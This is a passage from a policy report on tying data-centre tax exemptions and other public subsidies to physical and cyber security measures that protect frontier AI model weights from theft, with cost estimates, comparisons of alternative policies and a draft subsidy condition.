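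The Commerce Department negotiated each CHIPS award individually and paid it out as the company reached milestones, which gave officials repeated chances to check progress. Nobody can yet say how well the ten-year restrictions work, because most of that period remains. The government can also renegotiate. In August 2025, it took a stake of about 10% in Intel and dropped many of the milestones in the company's agreement, but kept the restrictions on foreign expansion.

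Power grid grants are a closer match because they concern the security of the equipment they fund. The 2021 infrastructure law lets the Energy Department require a cybersecurity plan from companies that receive its grants, including grants to make the grid more resilient. The plan must explain how the recipient will maintain and improve its security throughout the project. The department does not appear to have published an assessment of whether recipients followed their plans.

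Requiring a security plan does not ensure that the plan is adequate, as an older program shows. In 2009, the Energy Department awarded about $3.4 billion in stimulus money for "smart grid" projects, such as digital electricity meters. Each recipient had to submit a cybersecurity plan for approval. The department's inspector general examined five of these plans and reported in 2012 that officials had approved three that were incomplete. Some did not adequately describe the security controls or how the company would put them in place.

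The inspector general attributed the problems partly to the program's speed, since the stimulus was meant to spend money quickly during a recession. Data center programs put officials under similar pressure. A state that promises a fast decision to attract a campus may have only a few weeks to read the campus's security plan, and few state commerce departments employ anyone who could tell whether the plan would work.

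## Whether subsidies should depend on security

States already ask for investment and jobs in return for their tax exemptions. They could also ask companies to protect the weights of frontier models. The argument for such a condition has four premises:

1. Theft harms people outside the company.
2. Competition punishes a company that slows down to secure its sites.
3. Builders have to include some protection early.
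4. Public help gives governments influence at that stage.

Each premise is at least partly true, but some support a federal condition better than a state one.

### Who bears the loss

Nevo argues that companies bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises an AI system. If a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a war, for example, the company's peacetime profits don't change. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of companies that deploy AI, expresses the gap as a formula. Let p be the chance of a breach, L the company's own loss, and e the loss to everyone else as a multiple of L. The company considers p × L, but the total expected damage is (1 + e) × p × L.

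Suppose a hardened hall cuts the yearly chance of theft from 6% to 1%, and a theft would cost the lab $2 billion. The hall is then worth $100 million a year to the lab (5% of $2 billion). If outsiders would lose four times as much as the lab, the hall is worth $500 million a year to the lab and outsiders combined. At a cost of $300 million a year, the lab would lose money on the hall even though the total benefit would exceed the cost.

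Nobody knows the real value of e for model weights. It is probably small for a model that open models have nearly matched, and very large for one that could help someone build a weapon.

This premise is sound, but it supports federal action more than state action. Texas has about 9% of the US population, so if the outside harm fell evenly across the country, Texans would bear about 9% of it while paying for the whole state subsidy. A state therefore has little reason to create a new subsidy to protect weights, but more reason to add a security term to an exemption it would grant anyway.

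### Competition and timing

Firms that invest heavily in reducing risks may fall behind those that put speed first, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Nevo describes the same problem in security, where a lab that spends heavily is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't. A requirement would remove that disadvantage only if it covered the rivals too, and a security condition on Texas subsidies wouldn't apply to a competing lab's site in Louisiana.

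Labs object to delay more than to cost. A subsidy condition can therefore follow Nevo's plan for SL5 facilities and require only a building that the owner can upgrade to high security later.

A security condition has to apply early, because moving the pumps and panels out of the three finished halls in the earlier example would cost about $1.5 billion in lost use. But a sales tax exemption saves a company the most when it buys servers, after the building is up. The state should therefore set the condition when the company applies. In states where every company that meets the investment threshold qualifies automatically, officials can't add a condition to one deal, so the legislature would have to change the law.

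Local governments can act even earlier. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* surveys the powers they have before construction and analyzes eight signed community benefits agreements, in which developers make promises to the surrounding community. A county could use a similar contract to reserve land for a second guarded boundary.

### Special Compute Zones

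The Institute for Progress (IFP) has the most developed proposal for offering government help in exchange for better security. In early 2025 it called for "Special Compute Zones", regions where the federal government would help companies quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, AI labs and computing firms would have to invest in protection against the most sophisticated attackers.

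IFP would base much of this on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct parts of the economy for national defense. The government could order suppliers to fill a zone's orders for transformers and turbines before other commercial orders. It could also lend money for power plants, with security requirements attached to the loans.

Getting power sooner is a strong incentive, as IFP's figures show. An Nvidia H100 accelerator and its share of the data center cost about $45,000, or $11,250 a year over four years, while its electricity cost about $550 a year. Leaving the accelerator idle for one month therefore wasted about $940, more than a year's electricity bill. Newer chips have different prices, but a company will still accept many conditions to get power a few months earlier.

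The government would also provide help that companies can't buy, with intelligence agencies advising builders, testing their defenses, screening staff and helping protect equipment shipments. IFP says companies should meet existing standards, such as FedRAMP High and the top level of the Pentagon's certification program for contractors, but acknowledges that these are only a baseline for AI data centers.

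Few projects would meet the 5-gigawatt threshold, since a cluster that size would cost $250 billion at the earlier rate of $50 billion per gigawatt. This is a weakness because a thief can take the same weights from a much smaller site. Conditions on quick permits are also hard to enforce. If a company breaks its promises after the power plant opens, officials can recover a loan or a tax break but not the months the company gained. It is therefore best to grant quick permits in return for security work done before construction, and money in return for measures the company must maintain afterwards.

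### What a $625 million exemption could pay for

At Texas's state sales tax rate of 6.25%, an exemption for $10 billion of equipment would be worth $625 million. That equipment would fill about two 100-megawatt halls, at the earlier estimate of $5 billion per hall.

The table gives rough costs for strong physical security in those halls, based on the report's earlier estimates and an assumed $100,000 a year for each guard.

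| Measure | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Building both halls to ICD 705 standards | $125 million to $500 million |
| 77 cleared staff for five years | $58 million |
| 20 guards for five years | $10 million |
| Inspecting every server once | $10 million |
| Total | About $200 million to $580 million |

The construction figures come from offices and similar rooms, so the real costs could fall outside this range. The total leaves out shielded racks and custom devices that limit outgoing data. It also includes the full cost of secure construction, although the owner would have to pay for ordinary walls anyway. Securing a site that needs only SL3 would cost much less.

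On these figures, the exemption would cover the security measures even at the high estimate, but not a long delay as well. Each month of delay costs $167 million if the equipment loses its value evenly over five years, or $208 million with IFP's four-year lifetime. A delay of three to four months would cancel out the entire exemption.

If a company spends $200 million on security, it could absorb about two to two and a half months of delay before refusing the subsidy would have been the better choice. If it spends $580 million, it could absorb about a week. A three-month state review of its security plan may therefore cost the company more than the security measures themselves.

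At the low estimate, the exemption would cost the state three times as much as the security measures, so a direct grant for those measures would be cheaper. Requiring security as a condition makes sense mainly where the state has already decided to give the exemption for other reasons.

### What states can judge and enforce

State officials generally lack the expertise to assess a defense against a foreign intelligence service, and they don't see the classified information about such threats. A state can instead rely on an outside assessor, as states already do for green-building certificates. That should work for SL3. At SL4 and above, the assessor would need help from federal testers, so a state acting alone shouldn't promise that level of assurance.

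A stronger objection is that states compete for projects and would waive the security terms. Recent legislation suggests they are less eager to attract them than they were. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) found that about 54 of 473 bills for the 2026 sessions, or 11%, would introduce or increase incentives, down from 32% in the set he reviewed a year earlier. In June, Ohio lawmakers were preparing to vote on a bill that would halve the state's sales tax break for future data centers and set standards for their water use, according to GovTech's *Ohio Lawmakers Set to Vote on State's First Data Center Rules* (2026).

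These bills show that states can impose terms, but not that they would insist on security. Voters notice higher electricity prices and falling water levels in their wells, but they are unlikely to notice stolen weights, so a governor who loses a $10 billion project over a wall specification will get little credit for it.

A state's bargaining position also depends on its neighbors. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that repeals could raise the cost of new projects by more than 7%, which gives companies good reason to look for states that still offer an exemption. If a neighboring state offers the same exemption without security terms, those terms only add to a company's costs. The first state needs another advantage, most likely spare electricity that lets a data center start running sooner. Getting $10 billion of equipment running a year sooner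 is worth $2 billion to $2.5 billion, several times the value of the exemption. States with spare electricity can therefore insist on security, while others may need to agree on common terms with their neighbors.

Federal law could also limit what states may do. A draft bill described in ClearanceJobs' *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Would Reshape AI Regulation* (2026) would bar states from requiring tests of models before release. A condition about doors and guards isn't such a test, and a company can avoid it by paying the tax. But a broader federal ban could cover it, so the state should limit the condition to the building and its operation.

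### Landlords and ordinary sites

The company that gets the subsidy may never hold any weights. Suppose a cloud company buys $9 billion of the $10 billion of equipment, all of it servers, and the landlord buys the other $1 billion, which is power and cooling equipment. The cloud company saves $562.5 million and the landlord $62.5 million. But the landlord pays for the walls, and the lab that rents the servers may not claim any exemption.

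A condition that applies only to the landlord would therefore demand the most from a company that gets a tenth of the benefit. A better rule would attach the condition to the site and require every company that claims the exemption to sign it. The companies can then divide the costs through their leases. The lab should sign before it brings in its weights, because it may be the only party that knows which models will run there.

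Most data centers will never hold the weights of a frontier model, so requiring SL4 everywhere would waste money. The expensive requirements should apply only when a lab wants to bring in weights that need them. Before that, a large AI site should only have to keep later hardening possible, which also suits developers that have no tenant yet.

### Unfinished standards and paper compliance

Assessors have no finished standard that specifies exactly what SL3 or SL4 requires of an AI data center. That is a good reason to delay a detailed legal requirement, but a state can already require simple measures such as spare land or wider entrances. For the higher levels, it can use RAND's lists until a better standard appears. IAPS notes that a standard would also let governments set procurement and export requirements and let companies show their security to investors, insurers and customers.

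A more lasting danger is that companies will work to pass the assessment rather than to stop thieves. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, for example, describes a steady series of Justice Department settlements in 2025 with military contractors that accepted cybersecurity terms without investing enough to understand and meet them. The government can punish false promises, but signing the terms didn't make these companies secure.

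If subsidies depend on security, the condition should rely on tests wherever possible, such as unannounced alarm drills or supervised break-ins. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that audits and certificates are useful signals because they are hard to fake. A written security plan is easy to produce, but passing these tests is much harder without real guards and working doors. A pass is still limited evidence, because foreign actors frequently breach high-security government systems, as IAPS points out.

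### Companies that refuse or build abroad

Some companies will refuse the subsidy. Those with the tightest schedules are the most likely to refuse, and they may also be the most tempted to neglect security. The state would collect its $625 million in tax, but the weights would be no safer. Any voluntary condition has this limit, which becomes more serious as models become more dangerous.

A condition can also drive companies away if it requires something they can't buy. In 2026, members of Congress proposed limits on Chinese equipment in defense-related data centers, and a senior Army official warned that US industry doesn't yet make some of the necessary parts (Bloomberg Government, *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push*, 2026). An Army official quoted by Federal News Network wanted Congress to "incentivize companies to build on secure federal land" instead of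 creating barriers.

*Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components* (Quesada, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment on Chinese components anyway. The Army wants these projects built, so its warning isn't neutral, but a missing part can still stop construction. A good subsidy condition would allow documented substitutes for unavailable parts, with tighter rules for devices that could expose weights or keys.

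A threat to move abroad is less convincing, at least for training sites, because of the legal risks and usually slower power connections that Brookings describes. IFP argues that theft is less likely to succeed inside the US because American intelligence agencies have more resources than their foreign counterparts. A subsidy condition that pushed a lab's training overseas could therefore leave the weights less secure. This is another reason to keep the early duties cheap and the reviews short.

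### The case against any subsidy

Some critics would end data center subsidies altogether. AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives* recommends repealing state exemptions, rejecting special economic zones for data centers, and publishing what each company receives. The institute argues that the subsidies take money from schools and other public services while data centers drive up electricity bills. It says one Oregon school district lost $18 million in 2024 because of tax breaks for Amazon data centers.

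A white paper from Senator Ron Wyden, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), similarly proposes removing federal investment incentives for data centers.

These critics raise a problem for security conditions, which is that a legislature about to repeal a wasteful exemption might keep it because it now seems to protect national security. Companies would have good reason to encourage this. In the earlier example, the state would give up $625 million to get as little as $200 million of protection.

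The objection is persuasive where a state would get the investment anyway. Virginia's tax department and legislative auditors disagree about whether its exemption pays for itself, so other states should be careful about assuming theirs do. A state should first judge its exemption on economic merits. If the exemption fails, the state should repeal it and protect weights through laws that apply to every company. If it passes, adding a security term is reasonable.

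The two positions can overlap. As a fallback, AI Now's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes conditions that include decent wages and benefits, so AI Now accepts the general idea of attaching conditions to public money.

### Other ways to require security

Federal rules for labs would apply to the companies that hold the weights, whether or not they get a subsidy. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders. Developers would describe their security publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request.

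A federal license could go further by requiring a lab to prove that a site meets a set security level before covered weights arrive. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would not create a license. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release, but the agency couldn't block a release. Developers would also have to make the weights available to the agency. If that meant handing over a copy, the government would have another set of weights to guard.

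**A federal tax condition** would avoid competition between states. Another Warner bill would deny an accelerated tax deduction to AI data centers that lack a green-building certificate, and Congress could require a security certificate in the same way. The deduction lets a company write off equipment at once instead of over several years. For a company that pays 21% tax and earns 8% on its money, writing off $10 billion of equipment at once is worth about $290 million more than deducting it in five equal yearly amounts.

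That is less than half the value of the state exemption in the example, but companies couldn't escape the condition by building in another state. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, estimates that Warner's proposal would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and reduce long-run economic growth by less than 0.05%. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson object that it would make the tax system significantly more complex. A security certificate would add more complexity, because guards and tenants change more often than a building's energy design.

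Congress could also pay for security directly. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for companies that increase their spending on AI security research. Companies would have to publish the findings, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The research could produce better tools for everyone, but a research credit wouldn't pay for ordinary guards and walls.

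**Procurement rules** already have a basis in the fiscal year 2026 defense act. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the act's security requirements would cover model weights and companies that host AI for the Pentagon. The Pentagon must weigh their benefits against the harm of slowing AI development, and the law sets no deadline for implementing them.

The Pentagon's existing certification program for contractors began with a law for fiscal year 2020, and the department finalized it only in autumn 2025. At the same pace, AI requirements would arrive around the end of 2031, after many sites now in design have opened. A newer Senate bill would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but its guidance would be voluntary (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

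Export terms are powerful because a foreign site can't easily replace American chips. The US government can refuse a license until the operator accepts security checks, and can withhold later shipments if the operator breaks the terms.

Insurers need to estimate losses, but they have no public record of frontier weight thefts to work from. Many policies also exclude some attacks by states, and insurance normally covers the customer's own losses, not harm to national security. Insurance may still improve protection against fires and stolen hardware.

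Liability could make the company consider the harm to outsiders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that where such harm is large and outsiders can't observe how well a company is governed, disclosure isn't enough and liability rules are necessary. Weight theft fits that description, but it is unusually hard to prove. If courts could trace only one theft in five to the company's negligence, they would have to award damages of five times the harm to create the right incentive. Those damages could easily exceed what the company can pay.

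| Approach | Sites it reaches | Main weakness for protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy condition | Sites that accept public help | Companies can refuse |
| Federal rules or licensing | Every site with covered weights | Needs new legislation |
| Procurement rules | Sites that serve the government | Slow, and limited to contractors |
| Export terms | Foreign sites with American chips | No effect on US sites |
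| Insurance | Insured sites | Covers little of the outside harm |
| Liability | Potentially all sites | Thefts are hard to detect and prove |

Federal rules for every site with covered weights are the best long-term answer, because a model needs the same protection whether or not its servers get a tax break. Subsidy conditions are most useful before those rules exist, when they can keep a region from filling with buildings that nobody can harden later.

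### A condition that could work

A state or federal program could use terms like these:

1. **Coverage:** The condition applies to subsidized AI sites designed for at least 25 megawatts. Every company that claims the subsidy signs it, and each lab signs before bringing in covered weights.
2. **Early design:** Before construction, the developer shows how at least one hall could later become a high-security area. The plan reserves land and floor space, and gives the hall separate power and cooling.
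3. **Higher security:** Covered weights may enter a hall only after it meets SL3 for released models or SL4 for unreleased ones.
4. **Assessment:** A qualified outside assessor tests the hall and reports within 30 days of a complete request.
5. **Reporting:** The companies report serious security incidents within 15 days, and changes of owner, operator or guard company before they happen.
6. **Recovery:** The state can withhold part of the subsidy or demand it back if a company breaks the terms.

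"Covered weights" should mean the closed weights of a current frontier model, including its late checkpoints. A federal body could keep the list of covered models and remove those that open models have matched. Until then, labs could declare which of their models are covered, with penalties for false statements. The 25-megawatt threshold, which matches the one for public reporting in Warner's data center bill, determines only who must plan ahead. A smaller subsidized site should still have to meet the higher level before holding covered weights, since even a 10-megawatt site could run hundreds of copies of a model.

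The condition should not delay ordinary halls. If an assessor is late or finds a fault, the hall can open for other work but can't receive covered weights. The state should also have a short deadline for approving the early design.

A public agency or the lab, not the landlord, should choose the assessor. Anthropic has proposed rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't pick the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The same proposal includes the 15-day deadline for reporting serious security incidents.

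Public Citizen's *The Secret Data Center Buildout* objects to the nondisclosure agreements that technology companies use when negotiating these projects. The public should be able to see who gets a subsidy, how much it is worth and whether the company has kept its promises, but it doesn't need to see guard schedules, test results or which hall holds an unreleased model. The detailed findings should go to a designated federal agency, since a state may have to release whatever it keeps.

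The same care should apply to other disclosures. Warner's data center bill would make public information about backup power, including fuel stored on site, that could help someone plan sabotage. An amendment published by the House Armed Services Committee (2026) would have the Pentagon report on physical security incidents, supplier risks and personnel problems at data centers on military land. Those topics are a good starting point for confidential reports.

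Because withholding money is easier than recovering it, the state in the $625 million example could hold back a fifth, or $125 million, until an inspector confirms that the finished building matches the approved design. For later breaches, the state would need a guarantee from a parent company, because the company that owns the building may have few other assets. Penalties should fall on whoever controls the failed measure. A landlord, for example, shouldn't have to repay a cloud company's tax savings because a lab lied about its model.

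A small fault should lead to a deadline for repairs, not full repayment of the subsidy. Knowingly bringing covered weights into an unapproved hall should put the company's whole subsidy at risk. Even that may not deter a lab in a hurry. If the combined subsidy is $625 million and the chance of getting caught is one in four, the expected penalty is about $156 million, less than the value of using the equipment for one month. Unannounced checks are therefore as important as the size of the clawback.

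The early duties should apply even if no lab brings in covered weights, because nobody can reliably predict a building's tenants ten years ahead. When the owner replaces the servers and claims another exemption, the program can update the standard and inspect the hall again. The program should not require SL5 until builders have shown that a working site can meet it and the federal government has agreed to help with vetting and testing.
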